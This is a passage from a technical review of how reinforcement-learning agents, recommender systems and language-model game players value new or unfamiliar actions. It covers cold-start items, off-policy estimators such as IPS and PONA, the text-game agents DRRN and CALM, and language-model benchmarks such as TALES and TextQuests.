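| Plain continued training | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Replaying old experience | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Learned masks on the network's weights | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

When the action set grew, even plain continued training came close to the 0.94 reached by an agent that always had access to all the action sets. The task made this easy because the three original moves, turning left, turning right and going forward, are enough to cross an empty room. An agent could ignore every new move and still do well. When the set shrank, the agent lost moves it may have relied on, and the methods differed much more. The results for the growing set show that the agents coped with new actions, but not how well they ranked them.

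New actions can also stay unused because the agent has stopped exploring. de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, address this for agents that store Q-values in a table. Their method, MORPHIN, sets the new action's entries to zero and returns exploration to its maximum, so that the agent at first acts at random. It also adjusts the step size to the size of the surprise:

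$$\eta^* = \eta + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta}{1+e^{-(|\mathrm{error}|-k)}}$$

The error is the difference between the Q-learning target and the current value. With $k = 5$, the setting in the experiments, an error of 5 puts the step size halfway between its minimum and maximum, and an error of 10 puts it almost at the maximum. If a new action turns out to be worth much more than zero, a single trial can therefore change its value a lot.

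In one test, agents in a 9×9 grid gained a "jump" action after 300 of 400 episodes. Maps of the learned values show that MORPHIN used the jump to find a better route, while an ordinary Q-learning agent kept to its old one. The ordinary agent's exploration had already faded, and near a goal worth 100 points, the jump's starting value of zero was lower than the values of familiar moves. de la Rosa and colleagues also report that MORPHIN learned up to 1.7 times as efficiently, needing 23,292 steps instead of 40,684, but they measured this in a different test, in which the goal moved and the actions stayed the same.

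In a traffic-light simulation, MORPHIN added more aggressive signal phases when it detected a change in traffic. It detected an increase in congestion and recovered quickly, but it missed a later change to lighter traffic. The rewards penalize long queues and wasted green time. If these penalties made the values of all the existing phases negative, even a greedy agent would have tried the new phases at once, because their values started at zero.

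## New items in recommender systems

In a recommender system, every item it can show is an action, so each new video or product adds one. The tutorial and software-tool recommenders in Chandak and colleagues' tests received new items in five batches, but large platforms add them continuously. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) write in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* that such systems receive millions of new items a day. Recommenders learn from what users have already watched or bought, so they favour items that are already popular. If nobody sees a new item, the system gets no data that could lead it to recommend that item more. Researchers call this the *cold-start problem*.

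In *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) split seven datasets by date and found that items missing from the training period made up between 25% and 95% of what users chose in the test period.

Researchers usually model a recommendation as a *contextual bandit*, a task with a single step. The system sees a context $x$, such as a user's history, picks an item $a$ and receives a reward $r$, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An item's true value is its expected reward for that user, so learning it doesn't require estimating the value of later states.

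### Learning from logs

Trying out every candidate policy on real users is slow and can annoy them, so companies also train policies on logs of past recommendations. The policy that chose the items in the log is the *logging policy*, $\pi_0$. It showed some items more often than others, and *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) corrects for this. It estimates the average reward of a new policy $\pi$ from $n$ logged recommendations as

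$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i|x_i)}\, r_i.$$

The fraction is the *importance weight*. It is high for items that the new policy would show more often than the old one did.

Suppose a video has three thumbnails, and the logging policy showed each of them 1,000 times:

| Thumbnail | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| No face, small title | 200 | 0.2 |
| Face, small title | 400 | 0.4 |
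| No face, large title | 300 | 0.3 |
| Face, large title (new) | – | unknown |

For a policy that always shows the face with the small title, the importance weight is 3 whenever that thumbnail appears in the log and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 3 × 400 / 3,000 = 0.4, which is correct. For a policy that always shows the new thumbnail, every weight in the log is 0, so the estimate is 0 regardless of the thumbnail's true click rate.

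IPS is reliable only if the logging policy has *full support*, meaning it gives every item some probability in every context. A new item always breaks this condition. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the estimate is then too low by exactly the reward that the policy being evaluated would earn from unsupported items. More data from the same logging policy doesn't reduce this error. According to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), the same failure occurs when the logging policy is deterministic, because it supports only one item in each context.

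Standard training drives a new item's probability towards zero. With a softmax policy and a single context, the IPS gradient for the new item's logit is $-\pi(a_{\text{new}}|x)\,\hat V(\pi)$. This is negative as long as the other items earn positive rewards, so the new item's logit falls at every step. Huang and Ontañón's naive masking had the same effect on blocked actions.

Whether training moves probability toward or away from a new thumbnail depends on how engineers record the rewards. If they write 0 for a click and −1 for no click, the best known thumbnail has an estimate of −0.6 and the new one still has 0. Training then moves all the probability to the new thumbnail, even though the thumbnails and users are the same. Sachdeva and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where plain IPS performed much worse after they shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1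 to 0.

### Three responses to missing support

The simplest response is to forbid unsupported items and rescale the probabilities of the rest. IPS is then unbiased, but the policy can never choose a new item, however good it is. The system also has to work out what the old logging policy would have done for each user, and after several rounds of retraining, it has to do this for a series of old policies.

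A second option is to fill in a reward for each unsupported item. A cautious choice is the lowest possible reward, much like the pessimism of offline Q-learning. When the lowest reward is 0, this is identical to plain IPS. Another choice is a regression model's prediction, in which case the error in the policy's estimated value is the prediction error times the probability of choosing the item. The widely used *doubly robust* (DR) estimator fills in predictions automatically, because it starts from a model's predictions for all items and uses the logged rewards to correct them.

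The third option is to limit the policy's total probability of choosing unsupported items, for example to 5%. This limit is easy to check because the average importance weight in the log and the probability of unsupported items add up to 1 in expectation. Suppose a policy shows the new thumbnail half the time and the face with the small title the other half. Its weight is 1.5 on the third of the log that shows the face with the small title, and 0 on the rest. The average weight is 0.5, so the other half of the policy's probability is on items missing from the log. In training, the limit amounts to adding a constant to every reward, which moves the zero point that caused the earlier problem.

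Sachdeva and colleagues compared these methods on a set of images with ten possible labels and on credit-card data. Forbidding unsupported actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. DR and limiting the policy did well on both datasets. Giving the regression model fewer inputs made DR worse but did not affect the limited policy. The researchers recommend limiting the policy for most practical uses.

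This recommendation gives only limited guidance on new items. The limit controls how much probability new items get in total, but IPS assigns them all the same value, so it provides no basis for choosing among them. The actions in these experiments were also missing only in some contexts. If a recommender has shown a film only to adults, a regression model can learn from their reactions, but it has no such data for a film that nobody has seen.

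### Predicting a new item from its features

In *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026) study items that the logging policy never showed to anyone. They describe each item by a list of features, such as the kind of person on a thumbnail and the position and size of the thumbnail's title. A new item may then have features that all appear in the logged data, but not in that combination.

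If the effects of the features are additive, the logs are enough to calculate the new thumbnail's click rate. Adding a face raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.4, and enlarging the title raised it from 0.2 to 0.3, so the new thumbnail, which has both changes, should get 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The factored Q-functions for robot joints and drug doses rely on the same assumption.

To use this in policy training, Kishimoto and colleagues adapt the *pseudoinverse estimator*, which earlier researchers had developed for choosing several things at once. Let $\mathbf{1}_a$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which features item $a$ has. Each logged recommendation then contributes the following estimate of the value of any item $a$, including a new one:

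$$\hat q_i(a) = \mathbf{1}_a^\top\, \Gamma^{\dagger}\, \mathbf{1}_{a_i}\, r_i, \qquad \Gamma = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\big[\mathbf{1}_a \mathbf{1}_a^\top\big]$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ records how often the logging policy shows each pair of features together, and $\Gamma^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. In the example, each click on the thumbnail with a face and a small title, or on the one with a large title and no face, adds 3 to the new thumbnail's total, and each click on the plain thumbnail subtracts 3. The average over the log is (1,200 + 900 − 600) / 3,000 = 0.5. Under IPS, all of these clicks had a weight of zero for the new thumbnail.

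The method has two conditions:

- *Independent support*: in every context, the logging policy gives each feature value some probability, though not necessarily each combination.
- *Linearity*: an item's expected reward is the sum of separate effects of its features.

As with factored Q-functions, a log that contains every feature value may not determine the value of every combination, although Kishimoto and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient. If the log contains only the thumbnail with a face and a small title and the thumbnail with no face and a large title, additivity implies only that the rates of the other two thumbnails add up to 0.7. The pseudoinverse gives each of them 0.35, although their true rates may be 0.2 and 0.5.

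Linearity is the more serious restriction. If a large title covers the face, the new thumbnail's true click rate may be 0.1, but the estimate is still 0.5. It is impossible to detect this error from the log, because a base rate and two effects can fit any three click rates exactly, whatever the fourth rate is. Larger catalogues allow a partial check. With five features of three values each, an additive model has only 11 free parameters for 243 items, so the logged click rates may not fit it. This check still misses any interaction that occurs only in unlogged combinations.

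Kishimoto and colleagues therefore relax linearity for the first $s$ of an item's $d$ features, which may interact in any way:

$$q(x,a) = \sum_{l=1}^{d} q_l\big(x, f_l(a)\big) + q_{1:s}\big(x, f_{1:s}(a)\big)$$

Here $f_l(a)$ is the value of feature $l$. The log must contain every combination of those $s$ features. Thumbnails might also differ in background colour. If the face and the large title have appeared together on blue, the method can estimate the same pair on red. The condition fails if the two have never appeared together. A larger $s$ therefore permits more interactions but fewer kinds of new item, and when $s$ equals $d$, the condition becomes full support again.

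For familiar items, DR needs no assumption about how features combine. The final algorithm, PONA, mixes the two policy gradients:

$$g = \kappa\, g_{\text{features}} + (1-\kappa)\, g_{\text{DR}}$$

A weight $\kappa$ of 0 gives ordinary DR, and higher values make the policy rely more on feature effects and usually choose more new items. Engineers choose $\kappa$ on validation data and can also require new items to make up a minimum share of recommendations, such as 10%. But validation has the same problem with new items as the training it is meant to correct. If it estimates rewards with IPS, new items count as zero, which makes low values of $\kappa$ look better than they are.

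### How well the predictions worked

The first test used synthetic data with 243 items, one for each combination of five three-valued features, and averaged results over 200 runs. The second used KuaiRec, a dataset from a video app in which 1,411 users have watched almost all of 3,327 videos, so the researchers could look up the true reward of nearly any recommendation. They grouped the videos into 117 items by tag and category, measured reward as the share of a video that a user watched, and averaged results over 50 runs.

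Unlike most experiments on new actions, these report both a policy's overall reward and the average true reward from the new items it chose. IPS, DR and a regression that identified items only by number never chose a new item in either test. Gradient steps alone would leave a softmax policy with a tiny probability of choosing each new item, so the complete absence of new items suggests that these methods ranked only the logged items.

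A plain regression on the features did choose new items, and on the synthetic data it chose among them about as well as PONA. On KuaiRec, both the regression and the fully additive pseudoinverse method chose among new items no better than random, while PONA did much better. Kishimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to KuaiRec's features, which have many more possible values than the synthetic ones, so each value has less data.

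PONA's overall reward was about the same as DR's in both tests, so showing some new items neither lowered nor raised it noticeably. When the researchers raised the minimum share of new items, the overall reward fell. It also fell for the purely feature-based method when they added interactions among all five features. PONA's reward fell less, because the validation step shifted its weight towards DR.

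### Giving new items traffic

Deployed systems can supplement their predictions about a new item by showing it to some users and observing how they respond. Wang, Jiao and colleagues describe a Google system that reserves part of its traffic for new items, which compete only with each other. A new item therefore gets its first views even if the main recommender would rank it below all the older items.

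The system has to divide billions of views among millions of items. A model predicts the probability that an item becomes "discoverable" after a given number of views, which means that the main recommender then shows it at least a minimum number of times. Items that would probably succeed with few views get few, and borderline items get the maximum. Unpromising items get a share that depends on how users react, in case the model is wrong. The model predicts whether the main recommender will come to assign an item a high value, so an item that users would love counts as a failure if the recommender keeps scoring it too low.

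First views can also go to the wrong people. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter that withholds a fresh video from a user if

$$p(\text{satisfied}\,|\,\text{user},\text{item}) < \mu - 2\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ is the video's estimated average satisfaction rate and $\sigma$ the uncertainty of that estimate. If the system starts by treating all rates as equally likely, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.29 for a brand-new video. The threshold is then below zero, so nobody is excluded. After 40 satisfied viewers out of 100, the threshold is about 0.31. In a live test on a short-video platform, the filter cut exploration views by 20%, while the number of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10%.

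Other systems choose between new and old items by Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible success rate for each item and shows the item with the highest draw. A new item's first draw comes from a distribution the designer chooses, commonly one that treats all success rates as equally likely. With that default, if the best existing thumbnail has a click rate of 3%, a new thumbnail gets the higher draw about 97% of the time. Large systems often update these distributions only every few hours, so a poor new thumbnail can receive most of the traffic until the next update.

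In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate the starting range that gives a new item a chosen probability $\varepsilon$ of beating the current best. They tested this method for 20 days on the gaming platform Roblox, applying it each time a game gained a new thumbnail.

| Method | Change in the rate of longer play sessions | Views that went to losing thumbnails |
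|---|---|---|
| Existing system | – | 64.1% |
| $\varepsilon$ = 3% | +0.20% | 52.1% |
| $\varepsilon$ = 10% | +0.19% | 50.6% |

The existing system also discarded all data on the old thumbnails whenever a new one arrived, so the gains don't come only from the better starting value. The new thumbnail won in about 72% of cases with either setting. A starting probability of 3% was therefore far below the new thumbnails' real chances, but it brought in enough data for the system to correct it. Roblox adopted 10%, partly because game developers could hardly see 3% on their dashboards and felt their new thumbnails were being neglected.

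Early feedback is noisy as well as scarce. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) reports a five-day live test on a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. Correcting for noise in the data on new videos improved viewing and responses such as likes.

### Codes that new items share with old ones

A traditional recommender learns a separate vector for each item ID, so a new item's vector is untrained. Many platforms now use *semantic IDs*, which are short sequences of codes that a network derives from an item's text, images and sound. The first code represents a broad category and later codes add detail, so a new item can share codes with items seen in training.

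Residual quantization, the usual method, encodes a content vector, but a single number can illustrate it. Suppose a video's content has the value 7.3, the first codebook contains 0, 5 and 10, and the second contains −2, 0 and 2. The nearest code in the first codebook is 5, which leaves a remainder of 2.3, and the code nearest to that remainder in the second is 2. A new video with the value 6.9 gets the same two codes, so the recommender applies what it has learned about the first video to the new one but can't tell them apart.

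Such collisions are harmful when the items are unrelated. *Stop Treating Collisions Equally* (Hu, Chen et al., 2026) trains the encoder to push apart unrelated items with similar codes while leaving related ones close together. In a five-day live test on 5% of traffic to the shopping service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, completed orders in one cold-start segment rose by up to 6.42%.

*IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, lists deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta in which ranking models that took semantic IDs as inputs handled new items better. In one of the largest live tests, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Item IDs*, replaced the video numbers in users' watch histories with the first two codes of each video. Satisfied views rose by 0.86% overall and 6.81% for recently uploaded videos. The change affected how the model processes a user's history, so part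 of the gain may come from representing viewers of new videos better rather than scoring new videos better.

Semantic IDs help much less with new items when a model generates their codes one at a time. Peng and colleagues tested TIGER, a well-known model that works this way, on items that appeared after its training. They compared it with a variant that keeps TIGER's summary of the user but scores candidate items directly. The table shows how often the top 20 recommendations included an item the user later chose.

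| Dataset | Generating codes, familiar items | Generating codes, new items | Scoring items, familiar items | Scoring items, new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 1.3% | 0.02% | 2.2% | 0.83% |
| Sports products | 1.4% | 0.02% | 4.1% | 1.39% |
| WeiboDaily | 75.9% | 0.31% | 32.6% | 0.75% |
| WeiboTech | 41.0% | 0.00% | 16.5% | 2.93% |

TIGER never found a new item if even one of its codes was missing from the training data. On WeiboDaily, every code of every new item had appeared in training, but TIGER still almost always missed the new items. It did best when a new item shared its first three codes with an old one. Even when given the correct first two codes, TIGER completed the sequence for only 1.5% of new items, compared with 75% of familiar ones.

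Much of this comes from the training method, which lowers the logit of every code except the correct one at each position. A code that never follows a particular beginning in the training data therefore becomes unlikely there, just as the unlogged thumbnail did under IPS. The scoring variant found more new items, probably because it doesn't have to produce the exact sequence, but it lost more than half of its success with familiar items on the two Weibo datasets.

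Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, found similarly sharp drops across several generative recommenders. Larger models helped only slightly, and reinforcement learning sometimes made the results worse. Using titles or descriptions as identifiers often improved the results for new items several-fold but worsened them for familiar ones. Codes that depend less on their order reduced the drops without worsening the results for familiar items.

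Generative recommenders nevertheless work in production, where training continues. YouTube's PLUM (He, Heldt et al., 2025) trains on about 250 million examples a day, so a new video can enter its training data soon after people start watching it. In a live test, adding PLUM's suggestions raised the click rate on panels of short videos by 4.96%. PLUM also spread its recommendations over more videos than the older model did, 13 times as many for short videos, but this measures variety rather than how PLUM treats new uploads.

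Some operators still reserve places for new items. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a seven-day test at the video service Kwai Brazil. The test added separate components for watch time, sharing and new items to a generative recommender, each with a fixed quota of suggestions. The service's cold-start measure rose by 2.09%. The quota puts new items among the candidates even when the general model gives them almost no probability.

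## Language-model priors over actions in text-based games

Generative recommenders often did several times better with new items when they represented items by titles or descriptions instead of learned codes, probably because the network had already been trained on many of the words. In a text adventure, every action consists of words. The game describes a scene, the player types a command such as "open mailbox", and the game describes the result.

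A 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands, according to Microsoft's *By making text-based games more accessible to RL agents*. Few of them are *admissible*, meaning that the game understands the command and the command changes the game's state. Each game has its own objects and puzzles, so an agent that moves to another game must choose among commands it has never issued.

Much of the research uses Jericho, Microsoft's software for running games written for human players. Jericho can list the admissible commands in each state by trying combinations of verbs and objects and checking which ones change the state. This list, which researchers call a *handicap*, works like a mask supplied by the environment.

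### A value for every phrase

He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, built a network that can score any phrase. One part turns the description of the state into a vector $h_s$, and a separate part turns the text of an action into a vector $h_a$. The Q-value is their product:

$$Q(s,a) = h_s^\top h_a$$

In the deep reinforcement relevance network (DRRN), all actions share the same weights, so each update also changes the values of phrases that no game has offered yet.

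The DRRN's input was the number of times each word appeared in a text, regardless of order. A simpler model shows how this can affect the value of a new phrase. Suppose the value of a command to the delivery robot is the sum of one number per word, and all the numbers start at 0. Training in small gradient steps until "take the ramp" has value 5 and "take the stairs" has value 3 leaves "take" and "the" at 1.6 each, "ramp" at 1.8 and "stairs" at −0.2. The new command "take the lift" then gets 3.2, slightly more than the stairs, entirely from its first two words. "Ride the lift" means the same thing but gets only 1.6, because "ride" is also still at 0.

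Ji He and colleagues tested the DRRN on two games in which the player chooses from a short list of phrases. On the larger game, *Machine of Death*, the DRRN earned an average reward of 11.2, compared with 5.2 for the best alternative network. Eight human players averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 after practice.

Two people then reworded nearly all the actions in *Machine of Death*. With no further training, the DRRN scored 10.5 with the new wording. Its Q-values for the original and reworded actions agreed closely, with a predictive $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An alternative network that took the state and action together as input reached 0.97 but scored only 3.6, so a network's Q-values can be consistent across wordings and still be poor.

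The test also changed only the wording of the actions, not their effects. Some reworded phrases shared most of the original's words, as with "Look up" and "Turn up and look". The DRRN therefore coped with new descriptions of old actions, which is easier than estimating the value of an action with a new effect.

He et al. also tested the DRRN on phrases that the game never offers. In one scene, people in the street look up in terror and flee. The DRRN gave a value of 16.6 to "Look up" and −21.5 to ignoring the alarm and walking on. Among the invented phrases, it gave 2.8 to "Stay there", −1.4 to "Insert a coin" and −13.5 to "Yell at everyone". These values look sensible, but the game has no outcomes for the invented phrases, so there are no true values to check them against.

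### Learning which commands fail

In the treasure-hunt game *Zork I*, an agent may need many steps to find out whether a command was useful. It finds out at once if a command was impossible, because the game gives a reply such as that there are no trees to climb. *Learn What Not to Learn* (Zahavy, Haroush et al., 2018) used these replies to train a second network alongside the Q-network. The second network predicts which commands will fail, and the agent chooses only among the rest.

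For each action $a$, the method fits a linear predictor $\hat\theta_a$ to features $x$ of the states where the agent has tried that action. It eliminates the action in a state if

$$\hat\theta_a^\top x - \sqrt{\beta\, x^\top V_a^{-1} x} > \ell, \qquad V_a = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

The first term is the predicted failure signal, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The square root measures uncertainty and shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar states. Zahavy and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and the threshold $\ell$ to 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$ and a single feature that always equals 1, the agent drops an action if its first seven tries all fail.

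Unlike the validity classifiers in Craftax, this rule can never eliminate an untried action, because such an action has a predicted failure signal of 0. But the agent has to learn about each command separately, because the method gives each action its own predictor and doesn't use the action's text. For example, failing to take the house doesn't help the agent predict whether it can take the tree.

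The agent may also keep eliminating a command after it starts to work, because once the agent drops a command in some state, it stops collecting evidence about that command there. As *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) points out, elimination changes the set of actions but does not change the Q-values. A command that returns to the set therefore has whatever value the shared layers give it, as it would with any other mask.

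Zahavy and colleagues trained an agent to play *Zork I* with two sets of commands. With 131 commands taken from a tutorial, the agent scored 39 points after a million steps. With 1,227 commands, mostly combinations of 19 verbs and 62 objects, it scored 16. Both sets contain the commands needed to finish the game, so the extra commands made learning harder without lowering the best possible score. The smaller set also relied on the tutorial to identify which commands were worth considering, and an agent in an unfamiliar game needs another source for that information.

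### A shortlist from human play

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, took it from records of people playing other games. Their system, CALM, works in three stages:

1. A language model learns to predict what human players type. The researchers collected 426 transcripts covering 590 games, which gave 223,527 examples of a command and its context. They trained GPT-2 small, which had already learned from general web text, on the transcripts that didn't involve their test games.
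2. In a new game, the language model reads the last two observations and the command between them, and proposes the 30 commands it considers most likely.
3. A DRRN learns Q-values for the proposed commands from the game's rewards, and the agent chooses among them by softmax. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The probability of a command $a$ in context $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its $m$ words or word pieces:

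$$p(a|c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(a^i \mid a^1,\dots,a^{i-1}, c)$$

If "open" has a probability of 0.2 and "case" has a probability of 0.1 after "open", then "open case" has a probability of 0.02. This probability estimates how likely a person is to type a command, and it can be high even for a command that achieves nothing.

The researchers tested CALM on 28 Jericho games. The language model was not trained on any of them, but the DRRN was trained on each for a million steps, so only the action proposals were zero-shot. The table shows the share of the maximum score achieved, averaged across games.

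| Agent | Uses Jericho's list of admissible commands | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | No | 9.4% |
| CALM with a simple word-pair model instead of GPT-2 | No | 5.5% |
| NAIL, which follows handwritten rules | No | 5.6% |
| Random choice from CALM's proposals | No | 1.8% |
| KG-A2C, which builds a map of facts about the game | Yes | 10.8% |
| DRRN | Yes | 13.0% |

CALM's proposals were plausible enough to replace much of Jericho's list, but choosing among them at random scored almost no points. The language model narrowed the options, but the DRRN still had to learn which commands were valuable.

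On eight games, CALM beat both agents that used Jericho's list. In *Inhumane*, it scored 25.7 points, compared with 3.0 and 0.7. Yao and colleagues suggest that it benefited from leaving out admissible but useless commands that people never type, such as "throw egg at sword". But in *Pentari*, CALM scored 0, while the other two scored 50.7 and 27.2.

If the list omits a command, the agent never estimates its value. The DRRN could compute a Q-value for any phrase, but it receives only the 30 proposals. Further training can't add the missing command, because the language model is fixed and gives the same list whenever the context is the same. Only a different context, such as a different previous command, could put it on the list. BCQ has a similar limit in offline learning, since its Q-function ranks only actions that another network generates.

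The proposals often omitted admissible commands. Along the route to a perfect score, the top 15 proposals contained about 30% of the admissible commands, and the top 30 contained about 40%. Shortening the list from 30 to 10 reduced the average score to 5.6%, while lists of 20 and 40 did about as well as 30. The list of 10 contained mostly simple commands such as "east", and longer lists added phrases such as "open case with key".

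Omissions weren't the only problem, because the lists allowed considerably better play than the DRRN learned. Its average score would have been 14.7% if it had always repeated the best results it came across during training.

The proposals also depended on training with both general web text and the transcripts. GPT-2 without training on the transcripts failed to produce commands that the games could parse. A version trained only on the transcripts led to a score of 6.8%, while one trained on web text and a fifth of the transcripts led to 8.1%.

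### Replacing the words with codes

A good score doesn't prove that the DRRN uses the meaning of its input text. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) replaced every observation and command with a fixed random vector determined by a hash of its text. Changing a single word produced an unrelated vector, so the vectors didn't reflect meaning, and a person would have found the games practically unplayable.

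The agents trained for 100,000 steps on each of 12 games, with Jericho's list of admissible commands. The table shows scores at the end of training.

| What the DRRN received | Average share of maximum | *Zork I* | *Pentari* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| Codes for all texts | 25% | 35.5 | 51.9 |
| Full commands, but only the location's name as the observation | 12% | 29.0 | 21.7 |
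| Full text, with extra training to recover the command | 23% | 43.1 | 37.2 |

The agent with codes had the best average score, and the agent with full text beat it only on *Zork I*. Agents needed to tell situations apart, so providing only location names lowered scores, but they didn't need to know what anything meant. An agent that replays one game thousands of times can memorize which command earned reward in each situation. Jericho's list makes this easier by reducing billions of possible commands to a few.

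When commands are encoded as unrelated random vectors, the DRRN behaves much like a table, because training on one command does little to inform the value of another. A new or reworded command would get another random vector, so the value the network assigned it would have nothing to do with its meaning. A network that reads words can give similar phrases similar values, as the DRRN of He and colleagues did when tested on reworded commands. But the experiment with random codes shows that the network can reach the same scores without doing this, so a score in the training game doesn't show how the agent would value an unfamiliar command.

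The difference appeared when the researchers moved to another game. They froze the text encoders trained on *Zork I* and trained the rest of the network for 10,000 steps on *Zork III*, which has a maximum score of 7. The agent with codes scored about 0.3, as it would have from scratch, because random codes hold nothing learned in the first game. The ordinary DRRN scored even lower, apparently because its encoders had adapted so closely to the values in *Zork I* that they were less useful than random vectors.

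The version with extra training scored about 1, while the best agent trained from scratch reached 0.4 after 100,000 steps. While training on *Zork I*, this version also had to reconstruct each command from the observations before and after it, much as Chandak and colleagues' model did to learn action embeddings. This makes the encoder keep information about what commands do, even if that information doesn't help predict the score.

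Plots of the encoders' outputs fit this account. The ordinary DRRN placed states it had never reached in a separate region, even when those states were in a familiar room. The version with extra training placed them among familiar states with similar descriptions. But the transfer test involved only the two most similar games in Jericho and still required retraining. It is therefore modest evidence that this agent's values would reflect meaning in a new game.

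Yao and colleagues recommended testing agents on games they had never played, without giving them the list of admissible commands. Large language models made this practical because they can write commands in any game without first training on that game.

### Large language models as players

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 122 text games with a minimal prompt, which told them to aim for the highest score, reply with one short phrase and try "help" when stuck. The models had 100 steps per game and could read the game's replies, but they had no list of admissible commands. Weaker models often failed early because they entered commands the game couldn't parse and didn't work out why.

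Stronger models had mostly overcome this. The project's page, Microsoft's *tale suite*, includes results for 40 models from 2025 and earlier. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 100% on a set of generated cooking games and up to 93.1% on elementary science tasks, but at most 16.1% on the Jericho games. About 57% of the points in the Jericho games can be earned within 100 steps, so the step limit explains only part of the gap.

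CALM averaged 9.4% on its 28 games after a million steps of practice on each. The comparison is rough because TALES used 54 Jericho games, but o3 evidently started with a far better prior over commands. Practice can still make up for a weaker prior. In *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025), the best reinforcement-learning agent scored 103.4 on *Zork I*, while the best of five language-model agents scored 73.0 within 1,000 steps.

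*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 classic games from the publisher Infocom, allowing 500 steps per game. It measured how many essential milestones a model reached, since the games often give points for side activities. Models could return to any earlier point in the game, so a fatal command set them back only a few steps, and this noticeably improved their play. In a second run, each model also received the games' official hint booklets.

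| Model (2025) | Progress without hints | Progress with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% |

The booklets contain graded and often cryptic hints rather than a list of commands to type. All five models made at least about twice as much progress with the booklets, so they must have been able to write many of the commands they had failed to use without them. They had lacked a reason to choose those commands at the right moment.

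In long games, as the record of play grew, sometimes beyond 100,000 tokens, the models increasingly repeated earlier commands instead of forming new plans. They also made mistakes about what they had done, such as where they had dropped an object. Phan and colleagues found that most models couldn't get back down a cliff in *Wishbringer*, although they only had to reverse the directions they had followed to climb it. A growing context can thus make an untried command less likely even when there is no evidence that the command is bad.

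These models are now more than a year old, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect results on ARC-AGI-3, which has no text instructions, suggest that 2025 scores understate what current models can do. Old games are also an uncertain test of how models handle unfamiliar actions, because a model trained on a walkthrough can recall the right command without inferring its value. *Playing With AI* (2026), which tested six chatbots on *Zork I*, notes that their training data may include descriptions or walkthroughs of the game.

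Newly written games avoid this. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) generates text games automatically, and the six it used for evaluation have an average of 20 types of action rule. One programmer wrote a dungeon with ten rooms, three keys and a room that the player rotates with a crank, and reported in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* that agents still did badly at it. Claude Opus 5, running in software the programmer had written for it, later became the first to finish the game, according to *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*.

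Newer systems also use the game's rewards to gradually change which commands the language model proposes. CALM kept its language model fixed so that it wouldn't overfit to one game. *PriorZero* (2026) instead alternates between training a model of the game, which estimates values, and using those estimates to fine-tune the language model. In four Jericho games with 12 to 55 actions each, the language model got better at playing on its own, though its performance dipped temporarily at the start of each round of fine-tuning.

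Another approach revises the agent's instructions between attempts. *Meta-TTL* (2026) describes an agent playing *Balances*, a game of invented spells that was not used in the system's earlier training. The player has to copy spells from scrolls and memorize each one before using it. A second agent reviewed each episode and rewrote the list of commands to try next. Over six episodes of at most 50 steps, the score rose from 10 to 25 out of 51. All four versions of the DRRN in the blindfolded study had ended at 10 and never scored higher.

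The agent playing *Balances* made mistakes that someone following a walkthrough would avoid. It took coins from a pair of scales, which trapped it in a cave. It first tried to escape by adding a silver coin of its own, which failed. In a later episode, it put back the coins it had taken, and that worked. The language model had suggested both commands, and both were plausible, so the agent had to try them to learn which one worked.

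## Language-model agents given new tools

Language-model agents can send email, search databases or do calculations by calling *tools*, which are programs outside the model. To add a tool, engineers usually put its name, a description and the format of its arguments in the prompt. The model calls the tool by writing its name and arguments. The surrounding software then runs the program and adds the result to the model's context.

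The model writes the tool call with its ordinary vocabulary, so it needs no new output for the tool. It assigns the tool a probability as soon as the description is in the prompt, before any reinforcement learning with that tool. This probability comes partly from pretraining on text, as with CALM's game commands, and also reflects any training with other tools.

### The description as a starting value

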